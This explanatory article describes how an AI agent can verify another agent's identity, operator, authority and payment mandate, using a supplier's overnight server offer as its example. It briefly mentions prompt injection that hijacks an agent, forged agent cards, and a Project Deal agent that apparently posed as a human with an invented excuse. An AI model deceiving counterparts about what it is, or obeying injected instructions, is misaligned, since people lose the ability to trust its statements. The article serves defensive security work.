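# What an AI agent should verify about another AI before trusting or cooperating with it

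## What one AI agent needs to know about another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or messages on someone's behalf. In most current agents, a large language model plans a step, and the software around it carries out that step and returns the result, which the model uses to plan the next one. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, answer customers and buy goods, so their agents increasingly interact. Verification is how one agent (the checking agent) establishes facts about another (the counterpart) before acting on its messages, paying it or giving it work. Many verification procedures come from internet security, but some newer ones are specific to AI, such as methods for recognising a model from its outputs.

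Agents already make deals without human approval. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agents acting for 69 employees made 186 deals for real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to the employees for approval. The market was easy in one respect, because Anthropic had set up every agent and none had to find out who was behind an offer.

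### An offer from an unknown supplier

Suppose a company leaves a purchasing agent running overnight to buy server hardware. The agent gets a message, apparently from a wholesaler's agent, offering ten servers at $1,800 each if the company pays a deposit within the hour. It has never dealt with this sender, and no employee will check the log until morning. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of setting, where the two sides share no rules or mediator, an open environment. The purchasing agent cannot assume it knows whom the sender represents, what the sender wants, or even whether the sender is an AI.

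The two sides will most likely communicate over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" in a web address. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, guarantees that outsiders cannot read the data or change it unnoticed, even if they control the whole network. TLS always authenticates the server, which receives the connection, but authenticating the client, which opens it, is optional.

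In this case the supplier's agent made the call, so it is the client. It has confirmed that it reached the buyer's domain, but the buyer's agent has confirmed nothing about the caller. The buyer's agent can call back by looking up the wholesaler's published web address, connecting to it and asking whether the offer is genuine. The wholesaler's machine is now the server, so a successful TLS connection shows that the buyer's agent has reached that domain.

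A server can also demand a certificate from the caller, but the public web is moving away from this. *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025), an announcement by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free web certificates, explains that Google's Chrome browser now requires issuers to separate client certificates from server certificates. Let's Encrypt chose to drop client certificates, with a final cut-off of July 8, 2026 for existing users. For many such uses it recommends a private certificate authority, an issuer that an organisation runs for its own purposes. That works among parties who have agreed on the issuer in advance, but an unknown supplier will not have done so.

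A successful call-back doesn't prove that the buyer has reached the real wholesaler, because anyone can register a domain that resembles the wholesaler's. It also doesn't show whether the agent is authorized to sell ten servers at that price, which model writes its messages, or whether a third party has planted instructions in its input (prompt injection). Asking the agent doesn't settle much either, because it may make up an answer. In Project Deal, one agent said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online.

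The buyer's agent therefore has five questions to work through:

- Did the message come from the agent it names?
- Who answers for that agent, and what may it do? The person or organisation that runs an agent and can be held to account for it is its operator. A wholesaler might let its agent quote prices but not take deposits.
- Which model and software does the agent run? This can matter commercially as well as for safety. When Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model, the stronger one got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. The people on the losing side did not seem to notice.
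- What safety tests has the agent passed?
- What should the buyer's agent do if it gets no answer? With strangers this will be common, and current models tend to trust their peers too readily.

### Signatures, certificates and fresh challenges

Most of the available checks depend on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns any data, from a one-line message to a huge file of model weights, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two different inputs with the same hash. An agent can therefore check whether two large files are identical by comparing their hashes.

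A key pair consists of two linked values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign its offer, the supplier's agent computes a value, the digital signature, from the offer and the private key. The buyer's agent then checks the signature using the offer and the public key. A pass shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. If anyone had changed $1,800 to $2,800 on the way, the check would fail.

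Anyone can generate a key pair and attach a wholesaler's name to it, so the signature does not show who the signer is. An issuer (on the web, a certificate authority) addresses this by checking that an applicant controls a name, then signing a certificate that ties the name to the applicant's public key. The buyer's agent verifies the certificate with the issuer's public key, which it must already hold; browsers come with a list of accepted issuers for this reason. Credentials for agents work the same way, but can also cover an operator, a spending limit or a test result. The buyer then relies on the issuer instead of the supplier for the accuracy of this information.

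Keys leak and circumstances change, so issuers need a way to revoke a certificate or key, which means withdrawing it before it expires. McPherrin (2026), writing for Let's Encrypt in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says revocation is so unreliable that many programs remain exposed to a stolen key until the certificate expires, which can be 90 days later. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, and it plans to cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 45. Short lifetimes require the holder to keep renewing, which Reid and colleagues think suits long-running agents badly.

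Authority can become outdated in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 limit once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. Partway through, its principal (the party whose instructions it acts on) notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent doesn't check the limit again and closes a deal above the new one. By then the seller may already have set stock aside.

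A credential can also be genuine and current but presented by an attacker. An attacker who once received the wholesaler's credential can copy the file and show it to someone else, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the buyer's agent sends a random number it has never used before and asks for a signature on it. Only the holder of the private key can produce that signature, and no old recording contains it. TLS includes this step whenever it authenticates with certificates. The client's opening message contains a random number, and the server signs the entire handshake, including that number, with the private key that matches its certificate.

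*AgentDID* (2026) proposes a protocol for authentication between agents in which the checking agent issues challenges before they do any business. It also treats an agent's report about its current state as unreliable until something else confirms it. A fresh signature on the sentence "I am running the approved version" proves who made the claim and when, but not that it is true. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the program it has loaded, is one attempt to provide that confirmation.

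### Model, agent and running instance

A certificate ties a key to a name, but an AI system's name could refer to several things, so someone has to decide which. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry documents, distinguishes the trained model, the agent that someone has configured on top of it, and the particular process running now. It treats delegated authority as a further kind of identity that any of these can carry.

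| Level | What it is | How long it lasts | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights and architecture | Until someone retrains it | Model card, hash of the weights |
| Agent | The model with its instructions, tools and settings | A session or a task | Agent card, hash of the instructions |
| Running instance | One execution of the agent | Usually short | Short-lived certificate for the process |

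Evidence about one level reveals little about the next. A model card is a developer's description of a model's training data, intended use and test results, but it offers no cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one described. The supplier's agent might run a well-tested model under instructions that a fraudster wrote. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at the agent level, because attackers can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse tools without changing the model. A certificate for the running process shows that a trusted program is running, but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

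*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning IDs to instances. It defines an instance by its initial user and its history of interaction, so an instance corresponds roughly to one chat session, whereas a running process can serve many. The paper's reason is that an instance's behaviour depends on what has happened to it. If the supplier's agent read a malicious web page an hour ago, the buyer needs to know, but another copy that never saw the page may be safe. The paper compares this to aircraft registration, in which two Boeing 747s of the same design have different tail numbers, each linked to that aircraft's maintenance and incident record.

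In their framework, an ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string for the instance, and attributes, which are any facts that might help a counterpart decide how to deal with the agent. Attributes can cover past incidents, test results, the agent's instructions and memory, or links to the instances that created it and the ones it has created. Existing identifiers are more limited. An access token usually identifies a customer to only one service, and any attacker can copy a system's name into a request.

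One of their scenarios resembles the purchasing case. A user wants to be sure that nobody has hijacked another person's agent, so a trusted third party inspects that agent's interaction history for injected instructions and adds a certification to its ID. This reduces privacy because the inspector would see the whole history.

Copying complicates identification. When a user regenerates a chatbot's answer and continues the conversation from both versions, Chan and colleagues would count two instances and link each new ID to its ancestor. They admit that a user can avoid the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

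A larger difficulty is who would issue the IDs. The proposal relies on deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users, and leaves agents that people run on their own machines to later work. It suggests that an automated issuer, like the one that made web certificates free, might give these agents IDs. Two years later, Reid and colleagues found that the technical standards were mature but that no such issuer existed. The buyer's agent should therefore expect to meet many counterparts without IDs.

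### Valid, true and well-behaved

Suppose the supplier's agent does present an ID. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the buyer can rely on it. The ID must arrive as its author wrote it, the named author must have written it, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the buyer must trust the author. The third condition matters because an attacker could attach a genuine ID to their own instance. Encrypted transport protects against tampering, and a signature protects against forgery. For the link between ID and instance, Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching claims about origin to a piece of content, which could tie an ID to the instance's outputs.

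A credential that passes these technical checks can still contain false information, because its author can make mistakes or neglect to update it. Chan and colleagues leave this problem outside their framework ("Accuracy is not the same as verifiability") but give an example. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the system and its tests. An ID linked to that card could pass every cryptographic check and still describe an older model than the one answering. More cryptography would not fix this, so someone has to check whether the claims are true. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits for this purpose.

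An agent can make only true claims about itself and still behave badly. The supplier's agent may belong to the real wholesaler, have full authority to sell, run exactly the model it names, and still promise servers that are not in stock. Otsuka and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models, which can give different outputs for the same input, so proof of what an agent is cannot establish how it will behave. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore separates an identity credential, which covers who is acting and with what authority, from a profile that makes a limited claim about the agent's reliability. I expect most confusion to arise here, because a long list of verified facts about an agent is easily mistaken for a reason to trust it.

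A failed or missing check is also weak evidence of bad intent, because an honest wholesaler can let a certificate lapse or run an agent on its own machines with no issuer to turn to. A valid and true credential does give the buyer someone to pursue. If the deposit vanishes, the buyer can name the verified operator in a refund claim or a police report, unless the operator lent its ID to somebody else, which Chan and colleagues concede an ID system cannot wholly prevent.

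## Checking that a message comes from the agent it names

To call the wholesaler back, the buyer's agent needs an address and a way to recognise the right agent when it answers. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors find each other and exchange tasks, has a standard file for this called an Agent Card. Each agent that accepts requests publishes a card, a short structured text that lists its name, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and how callers must log in. More than 150 organisations supported the protocol in March 2026, according to *A2A Protocol Technical Update* (2026), and the main contributors include Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services. That figure doesn't show how many agents use the protocol, and nobody seems to have published a count of digitally signed cards.

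### Verifying a signed Agent Card

A publisher can sign its card so that readers can detect changes and tell whose key signed it. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how to check the signature, but leaves most of steps 5 and 6 below to whoever runs the checking agent.

1. Fetch the card. The buyer's agent downloads it from a fixed path on the wholesaler's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, and should check the server's TLS certificate as it does so. It can also find the card in a catalogue of agents, or its operator can supply the address in advance.
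2. Put the card in canonical form. A signature covers an exact string of characters, but two programs can write out the same card with different spacing or a different order of fields. Both sides therefore reduce it to one agreed text. They take out the signatures themselves, drop most fields that hold only a default value, sort the rest alphabetically and remove unneeded spaces. In the specification's example, an empty list of extensions disappears, but an empty description stays because every card must have that field.
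3. Find the key. Every signature comes with a small header that names the signing algorithm and the key's ID. The header may also give the address of a key set, which is a file of public keys. The buyer's agent takes the key with that ID from the key set or from its own store.
4. Verify the signature with that key. It covers both the header and the canonical card, so the check fails if anyone has changed either.
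5. Compare the signer with a list of accepted issuers. The specification merely permits clients to keep a store of trusted keys. With strangers some such list is essential, because the card itself supplies the address of the key. A card that a fraudster wrote in the wholesaler's name and signed with the fraudster's own key would pass step 4.
6. Check that the key is still valid. Clients must not use expired or revoked keys, but the specification gives no procedure for finding out whether a key is one. In practice the buyer's agent can download the key set again and see whether the key is still there. That works only if the wholesaler removes a compromised key promptly and the buyer's agent doesn't rely on an old copy of the file.

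According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, an operator has to decide beforehand which issuers to accept, where to get their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do after a revocation. For a first contact, the operator can require both the card and the key set to come from a domain it found independently, for example in a trade directory.

The computation takes well under a millisecond, and the agent can store both downloads for later use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the protocol, the standard software kits already include functions for signing and verifying. A genuine card can still fail the check if the wholesaler's software drops default values in step 2 and the buyer's software keeps them, because the two texts then differ and the signature doesn't match.

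Signing an agent card and checking the signature are both optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, treats them as separate settings, so a wholesaler could sign its card without any customer verifying it. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which describes an automated audit of such cards, treats unsigned ones as acceptable. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence about the publisher, and a forged card without a signature looks like an ordinary unsigned card unless the buyer's agent already knows that this wholesaler signs. An operator can avoid this problem by rejecting all unsigned cards, but that also turns away honest suppliers who don't sign.

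An unsigned card still offers some assurance if the buyer's agent downloaded it directly from the wholesaler's domain, because TLS protected it in transit. A signature matters more when the card arrives through a catalogue, a cache or another agent, because it stays with the file after the connection has closed. According to AG2, somebody who substitutes a card can send the buyer's requests to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

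A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the private key signed exactly this card, but the contents are still the publisher's own claims. The card may not even name a company, because specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the provider field as optional. Identifying who is legally responsible for the agent takes other evidence.

### Signed web requests

The signature on an agent's card does not cover the messages the agent sends. If the buyer's agent sends its question to an address in the verified card, TLS ties the reply to that domain. Here, though, the supplier's agent made the first call. The A2A specification requires servers to authenticate every incoming request, but callers get their credentials beforehand by a separate route, which a stranger will not have done.

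HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) is an internet standard that lets a caller sign the request itself. Web Bot Auth adapts it to automated traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of Web Bot Auth, a September 2026 draft for a working group of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and Major works at Google.

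The supplier's agent chooses which parts of the request to sign, writes them out in a fixed order, adds the signing time, an expiry time and the key's ID, and signs the resulting text. A further header, Signature-Agent, gives the location of the operator's keys. The buyer's side downloads the key directory from there, picks out the key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and verifies the signature. An earlier draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), requires the key's ID to be a hash of the key, so nobody can pass off a different key under the same ID. The signature must also cover at least the name of the receiving site or the full address of the request, which prevents anyone from reusing it at another site.

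That minimum doesn't include the body of the message, where the price would be. A sender can also sign a hash of the body under RFC 9421, so the buyer's agent has to check which parts the signature covers before it treats an offer of $1,800 per server as signed.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for users, signs its requests this way, and OpenAI publishes the key on ChatGPT's domain. Anthropic also uses Web Bot Auth in production, according to *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide last reviewed in August 2026. A blogger's explainer, *web-bot-auth*, lists Cloudflare, the hosting company Vercel and AWS as services that verify the signatures for the sites they protect.

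Sites can also check requests themselves. Engineers at SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, built their own check for ChatGPT's requests and described what the software has to get right. The path must not include the part of the address after the question mark. The software must not add quotation marks to the Signature-Agent header, which already contains them. It must also read the order of the signed parts from each request, because the order may vary. A mistake in any of these makes a genuine request fail. The engineers resolved mismatches by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's published code and comparing the text it rebuilt with their own.

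Someone who records a signed request can reuse it until the signature expires. In one example from Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a ChatGPT request is valid for one hour. It also contains a nonce, a random value meant for single use, so a site that stores the nonces it has received can reject a repeat. According to *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare doesn't check nonces and instead recommends an expiry time of about a minute.

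A passed check shows that OpenAI's key signed the request, but not which customer is using the agent or what that customer asked for. AWS still lets verified AI agents through by default. That is reasonable for an agent reading a public page, but an order for ten servers also needs evidence that the agent is authorized to place it.

### Where the key comes from

Both procedures are only as reliable as the evidence that the key belongs to the wholesaler. A2A and Web Bot Auth usually rely on the domain, because a key on the wholesaler's website is probably the wholesaler's. There are three alternatives to relying on the domain.

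Workload identity gives a name to a running program. SPIFFE, an open standard for this, is common inside large companies. The company runs its own issuer, which checks details such as the program's machine and account, then gives the program a certificate that may last only an hour. The certificate names the company's trust domain and the program's role, such as "sales agent". The program automatically gets a new certificate before the old one expires. Because certificates expire quickly, the company relies less on revoking them.

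A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string that leads to a document listing its holder's public keys. The web standards body W3C defines the format, but there are many methods for providing the document. Some put it on a blockchain, and one puts it on an ordinary website, which brings back the dependence on a domain. Another derives the identifier from the key itself, which needs no storage, but the holder can't replace a compromised key without changing the identifier.

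A central registry would keep a list of approved agents and their keys, much as a companies register lists firms. Its operator could vet applicants and remove dishonest agents.

| Anchor | What speaks for it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Works between strangers and uses certificates the web already has | Anyone can register a similar name |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | Identifies one program; short-lived certificates | Outsiders must first agree to accept the company's issuer |
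| Decentralised identifier | Needs no central issuer; many methods let the holder change keys and keep the identifier | Doesn't show who the holder is |
| Central registry | One place to look up, vet and revoke | Everyone depends on how carefully its operator works |

For the overnight offer, the buyer's agent can probably use only one of the four, the domain. SPIFFE would suit a supplier with a long-standing contract, because the two companies could exchange their issuers' public keys when they sign it. A DID would help the buyer's agent recognise the same counterpart on a second purchase, even if the supplier had moved to another host, but on the first purchase the agent has no history with that counterpart. A registry would help most with strangers, but somebody would have to do much the same job as the general issuer of IDs that Reid and colleagues found missing.

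### False passes

A thief with the wholesaler's private key passes every check above, because the thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's. The theft can be detected only indirectly. The wholesaler may find signatures it didn't make, or the key may disappear from the key set after the wholesaler revokes it. The buyer's agent notices the missing key only if it downloads the key set again before paying. An exposed key is easy to detect if someone carelessly copied it from a technical standard. These standards print example key pairs for testing, including the private half, and Lumar's audit flags any card whose signing key is one of them.

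Every check also passes when a fraudster uses a look-alike domain, because that domain has its own valid certificate, properly signed card and matching key set. The buyer's agent can detect the substitution by comparing the domain, character by character, with one from a source the sender didn't supply. Conventional software is safer for this comparison, because a language model reading the name as ordinary text may overlook one changed letter.

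Stale cards are a more ordinary problem. The header that A2A requires with each signature contains no date, so a signature on last year's card verifies for as long as the buyer's agent accepts the key, even though the wholesaler may have since withdrawn a skill or moved to another address. The A2A specification recommends that servers state how long a copy of the card stays fresh and attach a tag that changes with the card's content or version. A client with an expired copy can then send the tag back to check whether the card has changed, which uses less data than downloading it again. If the client got the card from a catalogue, it can compare the version number with the one on the publisher's domain.

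These checks can't detect the last case, in which the card is signed, current and from the right domain, but the program behind the address is not the one it describes. The wholesaler might have switched to a cheaper model, or an intruder might have replaced the software without changing the card. A signature ties the card to a key, not to the program that answers. A SPIFFE certificate is better evidence of what is running because its issuer has inspected the process, but the buyer still has to trust the wholesaler's own issuer. Binding the key to attested software is meant to remove that dependence.

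### How long the signatures will hold

Digital signatures are secure only as long as nobody can compute a private key from the public one. Two of the algorithms that agents use, ES256 and Ed25519, lost some of that security in late 2026. The A2A specification's sample signature uses ES256, which relies on the elliptic curve P-256. The ChatGPT agent uses Ed25519, which relies on a different curve of about the same size.

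On December 2, the US intelligence agency NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems now in use. In the accompanying guidance, the NSA asks operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including the family that includes Ed25519 and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from this list that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

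The list alone was weak evidence. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in any broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. But on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their models had found weaknesses in elliptic curves (kjfriedo, *Anthropic a OpenAI potvrdili slabiny eliptických kriviek*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz).

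It is much less clear how weak the curves now are. A day before that statement, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) noted that no public paper described the problem. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement by the NSA and two other US agencies that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda thinks this could mean that an attack is barely practical and that few organisations can afford it. If so, attackers are unlikely to target a wholesaler's own key early on for an $18,000 order. Keys that thousands of others accept, such as OpenAI's or a certificate authority's, are more attractive targets. A signature forged this way would look exactly like one made with a stolen key, but there would be no break-in to leave traces.

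The buyer's agent relies on TLS when it downloads the card and the key set, so it also depends on certificate authorities. Hurst (2026) reports in *Where else does P-256 live?* that Google plans to make Chrome stop trusting website certificates with a P-256 authority key anywhere in their chain, starting March 15, 2027. Agents that connect through other software won't benefit until that software stops trusting those certificates too.

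ML-DSA, the main replacement for current signature schemes, relies on the mathematics of lattices, and on November 30 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA. Using it against even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from feasible.

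For a lattice of k components, each of size n, the attack's running time is roughly n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. With k fixed, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and adds components to reach higher security levels, so the improvement doesn't directly apply to it. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon and doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

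NIST (2026), the US agency behind the standards, said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum algorithms. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. In October, NIST had already confirmed that it would deprecate both elliptic curves and RSA, an older signature algorithm, after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants a "measured approach" for most users (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The R Street Institute estimates that the NSA's list of steps will take months to years, partly because operators must set up new authorities before they can issue new certificates (*What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*, 2026).

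Agents have newer protocols and fewer old devices to replace, but the signer and the verifier still have to change algorithms together. Hurst describes the same difficulty in American caller ID, where phone companies can now get certificates for the stronger P-384 curve but can't benefit until every company's systems handle a second signing algorithm. According to *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare accepts only Ed25519 signatures, so an operator whose agent visits sites behind Cloudflare can't switch until Cloudflare does. Size is another obstacle for signed requests, since an ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes and an Ed25519 signature is 64.

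A2A makes the change easier because a card can have several signatures. The wholesaler can add a stronger signature and keep the old one for customers with older software. The stronger signature protects the buyer's agent only if the agent refuses the old one, because an attacker who can forge ES256 signatures would present a card with no other signature. Where ML-DSA isn't available yet, Valsorda recommends P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. A2A publishers can use RSA now, since the specification gives RS256, an RSA algorithm, as its other example.

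## Finding out who answers for an agent and what it may do

A valid signature ties the supplier's offer to a key and usually to a domain. But if the deposit disappears, the buyer needs a person or company to pursue, because an AI agent is not a legal person and can't owe money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to cars, which license plates and registries link to their drivers.

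The 2025 paper gives several reasons to want such a link. Buyers may be more willing to deal with strangers if they can seek compensation, much as passengers accept rides from unknown drivers whose identity the ride-sharing company has checked. In a dispute, the link is evidence that the agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal. The link also makes it harder for one fraudster to pose as many independent parties (a Sybil attack). One person cheated Spotify out of millions of dollars this way by streaming synthetically generated music from multiple fake accounts.

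### Linking an agent to a legal identity

In what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, someone authenticates a legal identity, such as a person's or a corporation's, and links it to an agent, one instance of the agent or its actions. For the overnight offer, an issuer might look up the wholesaler in the companies register, confirm that the applicant represents it, and sign a credential containing the company's registered name and the agent's public key. The buyer's agent would verify the issuer's signature and send a fresh challenge to check that the supplier's agent holds the private key.

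Many services already authenticate their users. Banks have to identify their customers, so they can trace an agent's actions in an account to the account holder. Other services identify users only by pseudonym. When two agents deal with each other directly, there may be no account, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable authentication system for that case.

The link between identity and agent is easier to break. An operator could attach its identity to the agent's messages as metadata or a watermark, but others can strip metadata and may be able to remove a watermark. A signature covering both the message and the credential is more reliable, because the buyer's agent can refuse any message whose signature has been removed. Chan and colleagues also leave open how many actions each link should cover. Tying every mouse click to an agent is probably infeasible, so they suggest linking groups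 of actions. For a purchase, the order seems to be the natural unit, since that is what the parties would argue about in a dispute.

The employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company that employs them may all share responsibility for it, and an insurer could take on part of that responsibility. The buyer's agent should check which of these parties the credential names. An employee's name is much less useful than the employer's if the employee had no right to commit the company.

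### Checking what the agent may do

The wholesaler may well run the agent without allowing it to take deposits. Delegation means passing limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to the next. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that contains the agent's identifier and properties, information about the user, and the agent's permissions and their limits. The credential is meant to let third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific actions it takes.

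Operators often put an agent's limits in its instructions, where the counterpart can't see them and the agent may not follow them. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that nobody notices. If the credential had stated the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested a human review.

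When an agent logs in as the user, nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described private equity firms whose AI assistants log in as partners to research acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The agents' actions look the same as the humans' in every audit log. The Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth 2.0, which lets users give one program access to their account with another without sharing their password.

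The Foundation's on-behalf-of model replaces this impersonation with a token exchange, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. The agent sends the user's token and its own credential to an authorization server. The server checks both and issues a new token that lists the user and the agent in separate fields and ideally grants only the permissions the task needs. A service that receives this token can apply different rules to the agent and record both names.

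Suppose the wholesaler's sales director has authorized a sales agent, until Friday, to sell hardware for up to $25,000 per order and take deposits of up to $4,000. The sales agent delegates collecting the deposit to a payment sub-agent, which asks the buyer for $3,600. The buyer's agent can then check five things.

1. Who granted the authority? South and colleagues require a cryptographic link from the authorization to the digital identity of the person who gave it. That could be an email account, a company account or something more robust, and a thief who takes over the account can grant authority too. The buyer's agent also needs some evidence that a sales director may approve deposits, which is best confirmed by a credential from the company itself.
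2. For which action? Permission to quote a price doesn't include permission to take money. Permission to make contact is separate again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called SAGA that authorizes contact with an agent and later requests to it separately.
3. Up to what limit? The request for $3,600 is below the $4,000 ceiling. If the authority also has a total limit, the buyer's agent can't tell from the credential how much of it other deals have used up.
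4. Until when? The credential has to be current, and the buyer's agent should ask the issuer whether it has revoked the authority early.
5. Did each hand-over narrow the authority? If the sub-agent's credential allows deposits of up to $6,000, the sales agent has passed on more than it had. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires the checking side to validate the whole chain and enforce this at every step.

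The last rule can be written as S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀, where S₀ is the set of actions the director authorized, S₁ is the set the sales agent passed on, and so on. Each set must lie inside the one before it, so no agent in the chain can have a higher limit or a later expiry than the agent that appointed it.

Some tokens enforce the rule by design. The issuer of a Macaroon, one such token, uses a secret key to hash the original permissions. A holder who adds a restriction, such as "this order only", uses the current hash as the key for hashing the new restriction, then passes on the new hash but not the old one. The next holder can add restrictions but can't remove one, because that would require the earlier hash, which it never received. In the basic design, only someone with the issuer's secret key can verify the chain, so the buyer's agent would have to ask the wholesaler's server. Ordinary digital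 signatures avoid this, since anyone with the public keys can check them.

CAPMAS, another system in the survey, uses Macaroons to hand over permissions but chooses which ones to grant based on the meaning of the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may make this choice. If the model grants too much at the start, every later check still passes, because the cryptography only prevents the permissions from expanding further. Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination, so a system called Bounded Agents keeps a history of the session, along with its permissions and budgets, and rejects prohibited combinations.

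The fifth check is hard to carry out between companies. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable delegation chain and no shared vocabulary for permissions. If one company authorizes "hardware sales" and its contractor's sub-agent presents "IT fulfilment", software can't determine whether the first permission covers the second. I expect agreed vocabularies to appear for narrow areas such as payments well before general ones, because amounts, currencies and dates are easy to compare.

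An agent that lacks authority can ask a human for it. CIBA, another OpenID Foundation standard, lets a program start a request on one device and the user approve it on another, such as a phone. This doesn't help if the user is asleep. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, also warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests approve them without reading. The counterpart then receives a genuine approval for a request the user hadn't read.

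### A payment mandate, accepted and refused

When an agent makes a payment, the seller also has to check the buyer's agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the seller a mandate, which is a signed record of the user's authorization. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for a broader protocol, describes how AP2 uses a hash to tie the mandate to the contents of the transaction, uses a key to tie it to the party presenting it, and returns a receipt.

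For the server order, a mandate might cover ten servers from this wholesaler at $1,800 each, $18,000 in total. It contains the purchasing agent's public key and a hash of those terms, and the buying company has signed it. The wholesaler's agent verifies the company's signature, then hashes the order in its own system and compares the result with the hash in the mandate. It also asks the purchasing agent to sign a fresh challenge and checks that the mandate has not expired. If every check passes, it accepts the order and sends back a receipt.

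Suppose the wholesaler's system has added a $400 delivery charge. The order comes to $18,400, so its hash no longer matches and the wholesaler's agent has to refuse the mandate. The agents can't settle the difference by discussing it, even if the charge is reasonable. The purchasing agent must get a new mandate, or the wholesaler must drop the charge. A third agent that copied the original mandate would also fail, because it couldn't answer the challenge.

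Repeated use is harder to prevent. If the same mandate reaches two of the wholesaler's servers at nearly the same time, both may find it unused and accept it. *Provable Authority* describes later work by Lan and others that adds a rule to AP2 that each mandate works only once, even when requests arrive together.

Agents with valid mandates can also each stay within a spending limit but exceed it together. For example, two purchasing agents sharing a $20,000 budget might each agree to an $18,000 order. *Provable Authority* handles this on the buyer's side. Before a payment, the system looks up the agent's current authority in the same record that governs human employees, reserves the amount against both the per-transaction and total limits, and only then issues a single-use credential. Reserving $18,000 for the first agent leaves $2,000, so the second agent's request fails. The lookup would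 also catch a limit lowered during a long negotiation.

A mandate for exact terms also helps the company negotiate. If a seller sees a general credential that lets an agent spend up to $20,000, it has a good reason to ask for $20,000. If the agents first agree on a price and the company then signs a mandate for that order, the seller never sees the limit. However, the company's systems then have to approve every order separately.

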